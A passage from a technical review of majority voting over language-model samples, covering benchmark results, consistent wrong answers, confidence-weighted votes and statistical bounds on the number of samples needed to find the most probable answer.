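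These results are less precise than the decimals suggest. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem changes modal accuracy by 3.3 points. When a model gives two answers almost equally often, the most frequent answer in about 80 runs may not be the true mode. Komiyama and colleagues also removed answers that their software could not read, so their figures can be higher than they would be if unreadable answers counted as errors.

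### Voting compared with reward models and judges

A program can use another model to choose the best answer instead of counting answers. A reward model is trained to score the quality of each response. Komiyama and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, among others, answer each question five times, and tried several ways of choosing among the five answers. In one, the model judged its own answers by reading the last 5,000 characters of the reasoning for each.

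| Choice among five answers | GPT-OSS, AIME 2024 | GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS, MATH500 | Qwen3, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 79.2% | 67.7% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| Reward model (INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B) | 85.4% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| The model as judge of all five | 85.4% | 69.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% |
| Majority vote | 88.1% | 70.1% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| A correct answer whenever there is one (pass@5) | 91.3% | 86.0% | 95.6% | 92.7% |

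The majority vote usually did best, even though it needs no second model and doesn't take the reasoning into account. With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, it reached 85.4%, ahead of every judge and reward model tested, while pass@5 was 91.0%. In the few cases where another method led, the margin was too small to show that it was better. With Qwen3 on AIME 2025, for instance, two reward models scored 89.4%, only 0.6 points above the vote.

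Voting over five answers gave most of the benefit on AIME 2024, where the modal accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B is 90.0%. On MATH500, the vote came within 0.3 points of pass@5, so no method of choosing among the same answers could have done much better. The largest gap between the vote and pass@5 was 16 points, on GPQA Diamond. Some of that gap is probably due to lucky guesses, since the questions have only four options.

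### Cases in which voting adds little

A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH500. Accuracy was 98% with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo concludes that a gain of 1.6 points does not justify about 15 times the cost. However, using 15 runs also cut the error rate by four fifths, which may be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences.

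On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 runs raised the accuracy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around ten runs and declined slightly after 15. Loo takes the decline as evidence that extra runs add noise, but with so few questions it could be chance. In these tests, a second model chose the most consistent answer, instead of a program counting the votes. The decline could therefore also come from that model's difficulty with longer prompts, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suspected was a problem in their own method.

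Agents, which act in several steps and use tools, have also gained little from voting. Mehta gave each agent three tools, to search for documents, read them and submit an answer, and had it answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each:

| Model | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
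| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes. An agent that begins with the wrong search builds its later steps on the wrong documents, and if it makes the same mistake in most runs, a vote returns the same wrong answer. The differences between models fit this account. Llama gained the most, and its runs had taken different actions by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Questions where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's.

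The experiment doesn't show that multiple steps are the cause, because it had no single-step version for comparison. Loo found almost no gain on the same dataset without an agent, so the questions may be responsible. Automatic scoring may also hide some of the benefit. It marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul", and voting can't correct that kind of error.

Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding which questions to answer. When Llama, Claude and GPT-5 answered only if three runs agreed, they were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but they left 38% to 46% of all questions unanswered. The improvement came largely from skipping hard questions. Under the same rule, Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 73.4%.

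### Being right once and being right every time

Newer models often score near the maximum on a single try but still fail when they have to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

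| Model | One run right | At least one of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column requires four correct runs on each of the four variants. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 91.2% chance of being right in every run, all 16 would be right only 23% of the time. The actual figure is higher, at 63.0%, because its errors are concentrated on certain questions. Across models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

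Kelly and colleagues did not test majority voting, but their scores show the most it could raise accuracy. A vote of four runs can be right only if at least one of them is right. Voting could therefore raise GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy by at most 0.1 points, because nearly all of the model's errors are on questions it gets wrong in all four runs. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the limit is 14.9 points.

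When errors vary between runs, voting can improve consistency far more than it improves the accuracy of a single answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each run of a question with two possible answers. If it reports the majority answer from five runs each time, the chance that one report is right rises from 90% to 99.1%, and the chance that four reports in a row are right rises from 66% to 96.6%.

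For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly at least once, so the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers in the final test came from misreading images, so the results are less informative about errors in text-based reasoning.

### Estimating the accuracy of a vote from stored runs

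Generating new runs for every number of votes would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually store *n* runs per question and calculate how often a vote over *k* of them is right, averaged over the possible choices of *k* runs. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a vote over *k* new runs, if the stored runs are independent draws from the same distribution. They also give a method that computes the average exactly from the number of times each answer occurred. A common alternative is to average over a few thousand random subsets, which adds a small error.

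Many published logs record only whether each run was right, which is enough to calculate the average accuracy, pass@k and pass^k, but not the accuracy of a majority vote. The vote also depends on whether the wrong runs gave the same answer, so calculating its accuracy requires the answers themselves.

In an example from Gui and colleagues, 8 of 20 runs give the correct answer, and a vote picks the most common answer among nine of the 20. If the 12 wrong runs all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. A log that records only whether each run was right is the same in both cases, with an average accuracy of 40% and a pass@9 of 99.9%.

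Even on a whole benchmark, right and wrong marks alone can leave large uncertainty about the accuracy of a vote. Gui and colleagues used stored runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three settings of GPT-OSS-20B on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many graduate subjects. From the marks alone, they could narrow the accuracy of a nine-run vote only to ranges 16 to 33 points wide. Adding the number of unreadable answers and the number of options per question reduced the widths to between 8 and 14 points. The exact accuracies, calculated from full answer counts, were between 39.1% and 66.0%.

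Some evaluations work around the missing information by counting a question as solved only if more than half of the runs are right. This underestimates the accuracy of the usual vote, which doesn't require a majority. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the usual vote scored a median of 5.8 points higher.

Incomplete logs make it especially hard to tell whether more votes are worthwhile. Going from 9 to 17 votes raised accuracy on SuperGPQA by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, as measured with full counts. Without those counts, Gui and colleagues could not tell for any of the four model settings whether the extra votes helped or hurt on average.

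Even full counts depend on how the software reads each answer. On MATH-500, Gui and colleagues measured 54.9% accuracy for votes by the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when they used a mathematical checker to read its answers. When they accepted only the last expression the model had boxed, more than a third of the runs had no usable answer, and accuracy fell to 37.4%. How unreadable runs are treated can matter even more. On an older collection in which 23% of the runs were unreadable, counting them as votes for one shared wrong answer, instead of ignoring them, changed the measured accuracy by up to 49 points.

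## Questions on which the most probable answer is wrong

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most of the questions in a benchmark. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over all 64:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
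|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can raise average accuracy because it can gain more on one question than it can lose on another. When a wrong answer is the mode, the correct answer has a probability below 1/2, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 percentage points. When the correct answer is the mode, voting can raise accuracy to 100%, a gain of up to 75 points with four options.

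Suppose that on six questions out of ten, a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. On the other four, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. A single run is right 36% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer from an unlimited number of runs lowers accuracy from 20% to zero on the six questions and raises it from 60% to 100% on the four. Voting therefore raises average accuracy to 40%, even though it lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

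Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and fixed the predictions before analyzing the other 151. The main prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions for both models. Among the 151 new questions, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on these questions was 31.8% with either one sample or 64 votes, so its overall gain from voting came entirely from the 47 questions Bahuguna had already studied.

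Llama's result is less surprising, because its single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model gave four options nearly equal probabilities, with small random differences, its most probable answer would be wrong on about three quarters of the questions.

The paper's later versions list 24 corrections and disclosures, none of which changed the main rates. Bahuguna originally wrote that the program broke ties at random, but it chose the alphabetically first answer. With random tie-breaking, voting hurts Qwen on 109 to 113 questions, compared with the published 112. Bahuguna also withdrew the original explanation of why confidence measures failed to identify these questions.

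### Votes with only five samples

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared voting with greedy decoding rather than with a random run. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. A vote of five samples replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions and corrected a wrong one on 4% to 12.5%. Voting was more accurate in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and dataset, by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen on MATH-500, voting lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%.

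The paper also calculates the accuracy of an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever either the greedy run or the vote produces it. The oracle's accuracy was 109% to 174% of the vote's. This is an upper bound on what choosing between the two can achieve, because choosing this way requires the correct answers. The oracle's lead over the vote equals the share of questions that the greedy run gets right and the vote gets wrong. An oracle that chose between two ordinary random runs would also beat either of them, so the lead alone is not evidence against voting.

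In many of these losses, the most probable answer may still be correct. In 80% to 90% of them the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in 42% to 67% the correct answer was among the five. With so few votes, the winner is often not the most probable answer. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples would solve the problem, but they did not test larger votes. Bahuguna's votes of 64 identify the most probable answer much more reliably.

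### The same wrong answer every time

At the other extreme, some wrong answers stay the same from sample to sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent in *Too Consistent to Detect* if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same wrong meaning. For 15 independent samples to all give the wrong answer even half of the time, that answer needs a probability of about 0.955 per sample, so a majority vote over more samples would still choose it.

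Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. In these families, increasing model size therefore mainly reduced the errors that voting can also remove.

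### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Models that reason usually also differ from other models in size, data and training, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning contributes to repeated errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off with the same weights. Althoubi compared the two modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question.

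The collision index measures how often the wrong answers to a question coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers

The index is the probability that two of the wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and three of eight samples give it. If the other five give 15, 15, 10, 10 and 107, the index is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.2, and 12 wins the vote. If they give 15 four times and 10 once, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and 15 wins by four votes to three.

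Each cell gives the average index with reasoning off first and with reasoning on second:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379, 0.509 | 0.297, 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141, 0.263 | 0.096, 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218, 0.253 | 0.163, 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650, 0.771 | 0.609, 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601, 0.748 | 0.590, 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But they are not independent, because they share two sets of weights. Only six of the ten differences have confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction.

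Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the averages with reasoning on cover fewer questions, and probably harder ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons on questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. One comparison had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine.

On MATH-500, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors, both for four models with reasoning and for four without it. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without it. The gain was smaller with reasoning because single runs of those models were already right about 96% of the time.

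Althoubi attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel. When wrong samples give the same answer, a correct answer with only a few votes is less likely to win. On questions where only one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). But reasoning leaves fewer questions on which most samples are wrong. When the same weights were run with reasoning instead of without it, the average share of questions with at most three correct samples out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

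Whether voting helps reasoning models more than other models depends on the benchmark. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, voting removed 16.3% of the errors for reasoning models and 9.1% for the others. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning reduced the share of questions on which most of Qwen3-8B's samples were wrong, but only from 47.0% to 33.9%.

### Preferences for an option's position

On multiple-choice questions, a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly because it favors or avoids a particular letter. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on 48 questions chosen from GPQA Diamond, 12 for each correct answer letter. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

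The most frequent answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there, while an unbiased model would choose it about 25% of the time.

Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 after the answer options were shuffled. A bias against option D should lower accuracy by about the same amount in every order, so it does not explain the drop by itself. With 48 questions, part of the drop may be due to chance.

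The most probable answer therefore depends partly on how the user lists the options. Changing the order between samples would average out such preferences, much as Zawistowski averaged ratings from two prompts with opposite orders.

The collision index also rose with reasoning on the mathematics benchmarks, whose questions have no options. This is the better evidence that position doesn't explain the effect of reasoning. Althoubi argues that position can't explain it because the weights and the prompt are the same in both modes, but reasoning could change how strongly a model prefers certain letters.

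### Whether agreement indicates a correct answer

A user who can't check an answer might trust it if most of the samples agree. Ding examined this using 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, drawn by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The table combines Ding's results for GPQA Diamond with Bahuguna's. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, and it counts as high at 80% or more in Ding's data and 75% or more in Bahuguna's.

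| Model | Results with high agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 71% |

GPT-4.1's answers to the same question agreed with each other more often than the smaller models' answers did, but voting over them gave the correct answer only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. The course had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. A few GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or mislabeled,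 which would make some correct answers look like consistent errors.

On open-ended mathematics, agreement better predicts whether the vote is right. Ding calculated the rank correlation between the two for each model and prompt, and it ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

Althoubi also used the AUROC, which is the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC of agreement was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, but between 0.61 and 0.80 for eight models on GPQA Diamond.

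Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is K + (1 − K)/4. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its readable answers to GPQA Diamond, which gives *K* = 0.18 and implies that 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score based on the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would reach an AUROC of only 0.735 here. Agreement reached 0.605.

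Agreement between samples does not help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it separated correct answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly below chance. This follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors do not vary between samples, while some correct answers do.

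Bahuguna also tested a rule that used agreement to decide when to vote. It accepted the most frequent answer among eight samples if that answer had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise used all 64 samples. With Qwen, the rule was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for always using 64. If someone who knew the correct answers had chosen the best number of votes for each question, accuracy would have been 48.6%. Bahuguna estimates that this upper bound is several points too high because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to score the result.

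### Confidence within a single run

Another sign of the model's confidence is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is low when a single token has nearly all the probability. Averaging this entropy over a whole response did not help Bahuguna decide when to vote. The responses had about 600 tokens on average, only one of which was the answer. In one set of 2,560 samples, the average entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens and 0.2237 without the answer token, so the average almost entirely reflected the wording of the reasoning. The entropy at the answer token was 0.0536.

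Bahuguna then measured the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the best alternative. For samples that disagreed with their question's most frequent answer, the median margin was at least 20.4, so in at least half of them the model favored its chosen letter over the best alternative by odds of more than 700 million to one. The model can therefore give different answers to the same question in two samples and be nearly certain of each when it writes the letter. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the letter, so the uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model produces.

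Across different questions, the margin was above 10 more often for correct samples (82.0%) than for wrong ones (76.2%). But when Bahuguna compared correct and wrong samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.2.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) explains how confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help choose between two answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it reports a confidence of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. Its scores match its accuracy, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

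The reasoning may be more informative than the final token. Bahuguna cites a 2026 experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and had the model complete them again. Correct traces led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did. Within single questions, the AUROC for distinguishing correct traces from wrong ones this way was between 0.54 and 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

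### Giving confident answers more votes

If confidence can separate good samples from bad ones within a question, a weighted vote could correct some wrong modes. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their version confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC. It gives each response a confidence score *cᵢ* and then a weight:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T), with the sum taken over all responses to the question

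The answer with the largest total weight wins. When *T* is high, the weights are almost equal and the result is a plain vote. When *T* is near zero, the most confident response determines the result. Suppose two responses give 12 with confidence 0.5 and a third gives 15 with confidence 0.9. At *T* = 1, the answer 12 wins with 57% of the weight. At *T* = 0.2, the answer 15 wins with 79%.

The researchers tested nine open models on four benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions to choose *T*. The best score was the probability of "yes" when the model was asked, after each response, whether the response was correct. With ten responses, CISC's accuracy was 1.1% higher than a plain vote's in relative terms, which would be 0.8 points for a model with 70% accuracy. A plain vote needed 18.6 responses on average to match it. Accuracy rises slowly after the first few votes, so a small gain in accuracy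 corresponds to a large saving in responses.

Between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, this score was higher for the correct one 62.3% of the time. A verbal yes-or-no rating had the lowest calibration error of the four scores tested, but it ranked the correct response higher only 52.2% of the time and gave the smallest gain.

DeepConf, a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2026, scores each reasoning trace from its token probabilities instead of asking the model for a rating. It divides the trace into groups of tokens, calculates a confidence for each group, and combines these into one score.

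*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) weights each vote using only the length of its trace. Several earlier studies had found that longer traces are less often correct, perhaps because a model that is stuck keeps repeating itself. The method starts by giving shorter traces more weight, then adjusts the relationship between length and weight from question to question. It has no correct answers to guide this adjustment, so it treats the winner of an unweighted vote as correct. When the most common answer is wrong, the method therefore fits its weights to a wrong answer.

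In three sets of tests, average accuracy was higher with length weighting than with a plain vote: 58.9% versus 57.1% with 16 samples, 73.7% versus 71.8% with four, and 62.4% versus 56.7% with ten.

### Why the reported gains differ

Althoubi found no such benefit after testing seven kinds of weighted vote on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Six used one signal each: a trained probe, token entropy, answer log-probability, length, agreement, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

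The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If exactly one of the two was right in each of those cases, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average.

The test could hardly have detected a gain of that size. Two votes that differ on 1.5% of 500 questions differ on only seven or eight. Even if the weighted vote won all eight, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.008, and with 280 tests the smallest p-value must be below 0.00018 to count as significant. The other benchmarks had only 83 to 300 questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues used 1,320 to 5,761 questions per benchmark and averaged over many random subsets of 30 stored responses, so they could detect much smaller differences. The lack of a significant result is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that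 weighting hardly ever changed the answer.

The choice of weights may explain why weighting the votes changed so little. Weighting by agreement can't change the winner, because the answer with the most votes also gets the most weight. Other scores may be too similar across samples to matter. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that their best score reduced the number of samples needed by 46% with a tuned value of *T*, but by only 32% with the raw scores as weights.

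The studies also used different models. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested models without built-in reasoning, whereas half of Althoubi's were reasoning models that had little room to improve on MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on even reversed the effect of answer log-probability in the combined score, so that a high value counted against an answer instead of in its favor.

Differences in the samples or in answer extraction may account for part of the gain from length weighting. In the first and third sets of tests, Parascandolo and colleagues took the results for the plain vote from earlier papers, so the two methods did not vote over the same samples. For OLMo-2-7B on the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 42.5% with the plain vote in the earlier paper and 54.2% with length weighting. Weighting alone could produce this gain only if it changed the winning answer on at least 11.7% of the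 questions, about eight times as often as in Althoubi's tests.

Small benchmarks also add noise. On the 15 problems of the second AIME paper of 2025, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 79.4% with length weighting and 93.3% with the plain vote, a difference of about two problems.

Length was also a strong signal in Althoubi's data, with an AUROC of up to 0.965. But that figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, and models write more on hard questions. Like the answer-token margin, length may identify hard questions without identifying the better of two answers to the same question.

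Althoubi did not test votes with more than eight samples or methods that discard low-confidence samples, so the results don't rule out gains from either.

### From small open models to the strongest ones

The high rates of wrong modes in Bahuguna's study can't occur in a model that is right most of the time. By the bound given earlier, a model that is right in 95% of single runs has a wrong mode on at most 10% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B is right in only 34.2% of single runs, so the bound sets no limit on how many of its modes are wrong.

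Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models but could not do so within the budget. One was not available from the provider, and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. Althoubi's comparison fills this gap only for open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Ding ran a small test of three Claude models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. These accuracies are low for such models. Komiyama and colleagues measured 72% in single runs of the much smaller Qwen3-30B on the full benchmark. Ding's prompts asked for a direct answer, so the results may be a poor guide to how Opus 4.7 performs when it reasons at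 length.

Bahuguna also summarizes results for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova. The two models answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where at least 80% of their answers to different wordings agreed, so these consistent errors would make up about 6% of all answers. If nearly all the correct answers were equally consistent, about one consistent answer in 16 would be wrong, compared with the 48% that Ding found for GPT-4.1. Agreement would then be a much better sign that an answer is correct, but checking for agreement would still miss most of the errors.

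GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were also mostly consistent on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that Kelly and colleagues chose because people find them easy. Voting over the model's own answers can't correct such errors, so a user would need another source of information, such as a different model.

The evidence on whether other models make the same mistakes is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They then trained an error detector on a second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

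Ding found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected from each model's preference for certain letters. This figure isn't directly comparable with that of Tan and colleagues, who also counted questions that the second model got right and used questions with no fixed list of options. On the financial questions, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on the same question 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

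## Estimating the most probable answer from a fixed number of samples

A majority vote can miss the mode because it counts a limited number of samples. The vote is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it uses random draws to approximate something too hard to compute directly. The share of runs that return 12 estimates the probability of 12, and the vote returns the answer with the highest estimate.

The number of samples needed depends mainly on the gap in probability between the mode and the runner-up. In the word problem, 12 has a probability of 0.40 and 15 has 0.25, so a vote over about 80 samples returns 12 around 95% of the time. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.38, reaching the same reliability would take more than 5,000 samples.

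### The exact probability of missing the mode

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give an exact formula for a question with *k* possible answers whose probabilities p₁, …, p_k are known. Let *n* be the number of samples, x_j the number of samples that return answer *j*, and *c* the mode. Then

Pr(the vote misses the mode) = Σ [n! / (x₁! × … × x_k!)] × p₁^x₁ × … × p_k^x_k

where the sum covers every combination of counts in which x_c is no larger than the highest count of any other answer. The fraction is the number of orders in which the samples could arrive, and the rest is the probability of each order. The formula assumes independent runs and a single most probable answer, and it counts a tied vote as a miss.

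With three samples of the word problem, 12 wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has a probability of 0.352. The formula gives a 0.648 chance of a miss. That figure includes a 0.328 chance of a three-way tie, in which 12 and two other answers each appear once. If the program breaks these ties at random, 12 wins a third of them, and the chance of a miss falls to 0.539.

The number of combinations grows quickly with *n*. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan shorten the calculation by adding one rival at a time and tracking only the votes for the mode, the highest count among the rivals so far, and the total. Even so, they consider it practical only up to about 50 samples.

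### Bounds and the normal approximation

Simpler formulas describe the mode's lead over one rival at a time. Each sample raises the lead by 1 if it returns the mode, lowers it by 1 if it returns the rival, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the mode has probability p_c and the rival p_j, the change per sample has mean δ = p_c − p_j and variance σ² = p_c + p_j − δ². After *n* samples, the lead has mean *n*δ and standard deviation σ√*n*.

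The vote misses the mode only if the lead over some rival is zero or negative. These are three ways to estimate or limit the probability of that for one rival:

Normal approximation: Φ(−δ√n / σ)

Chernoff bound: [1 − (√p_c − √p_j)²]ⁿ

Hoeffding bound: exp(−nδ² / 2)

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, so Φ(−1.645) is 0.05. Adding the results for all rivals gives a figure for the whole vote. The two bounds are never below the true probability, but the approximation can be. Hoeffding's bound uses only the difference between the two probabilities, whereas Chernoff's uses the probabilities themselves. Bernstein's bound, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give, uses the variance.

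They simplify Hoeffding's bound further by treating every rival as if it were as probable as the runner-up. If ε is the acceptable chance of a miss and δ is now the gap to the runner-up, it is then enough to draw

n ≥ (2 / δ²) × ln[(k − 1) / ε]

The word problem has 23 possible answers, so *k* − 1 is 22. The gap is 0.15 and σ² is 0.6275. The table shows how many samples each formula requires for a 5% chance of a miss. The last column applies to a version in which the answer 15 has a probability of 0.38 and 10 has a probability of 0.02.

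| Formula | Runner-up at 0.25 | Runner-up at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, runner-up only | 76 | about 5,300 |
| Chernoff bound | 170 | about 11,700 |
| Bernstein bound | 183 | about 11,800 |
| Hoeffding bound, rival by rival | 267 | about 15,000 |
| Hoeffding bound, simplified | 542 | about 30,400 |

Including the other rivals raises the normal approximation from 76 to 77. Counting ties as misses and applying a standard correction for whole numbers raises it to 83.

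The simplified Hoeffding bound is so high because it treats each of the twenty stray answers as having a probability of 0.25. Feng and colleagues avoid this by combining the rarest answers into one, as long as their total probability is lower than the runner-up's. Combining them can only make a miss more likely, so a bound for the combined version also holds for the original. The stray answers have a total probability of 0.20, so they can be combined, which leaves three rivals and lowers the number of samples required from 542 to 364. This is especially useful for open questions, where the number of different wrong answers may be unlimited.

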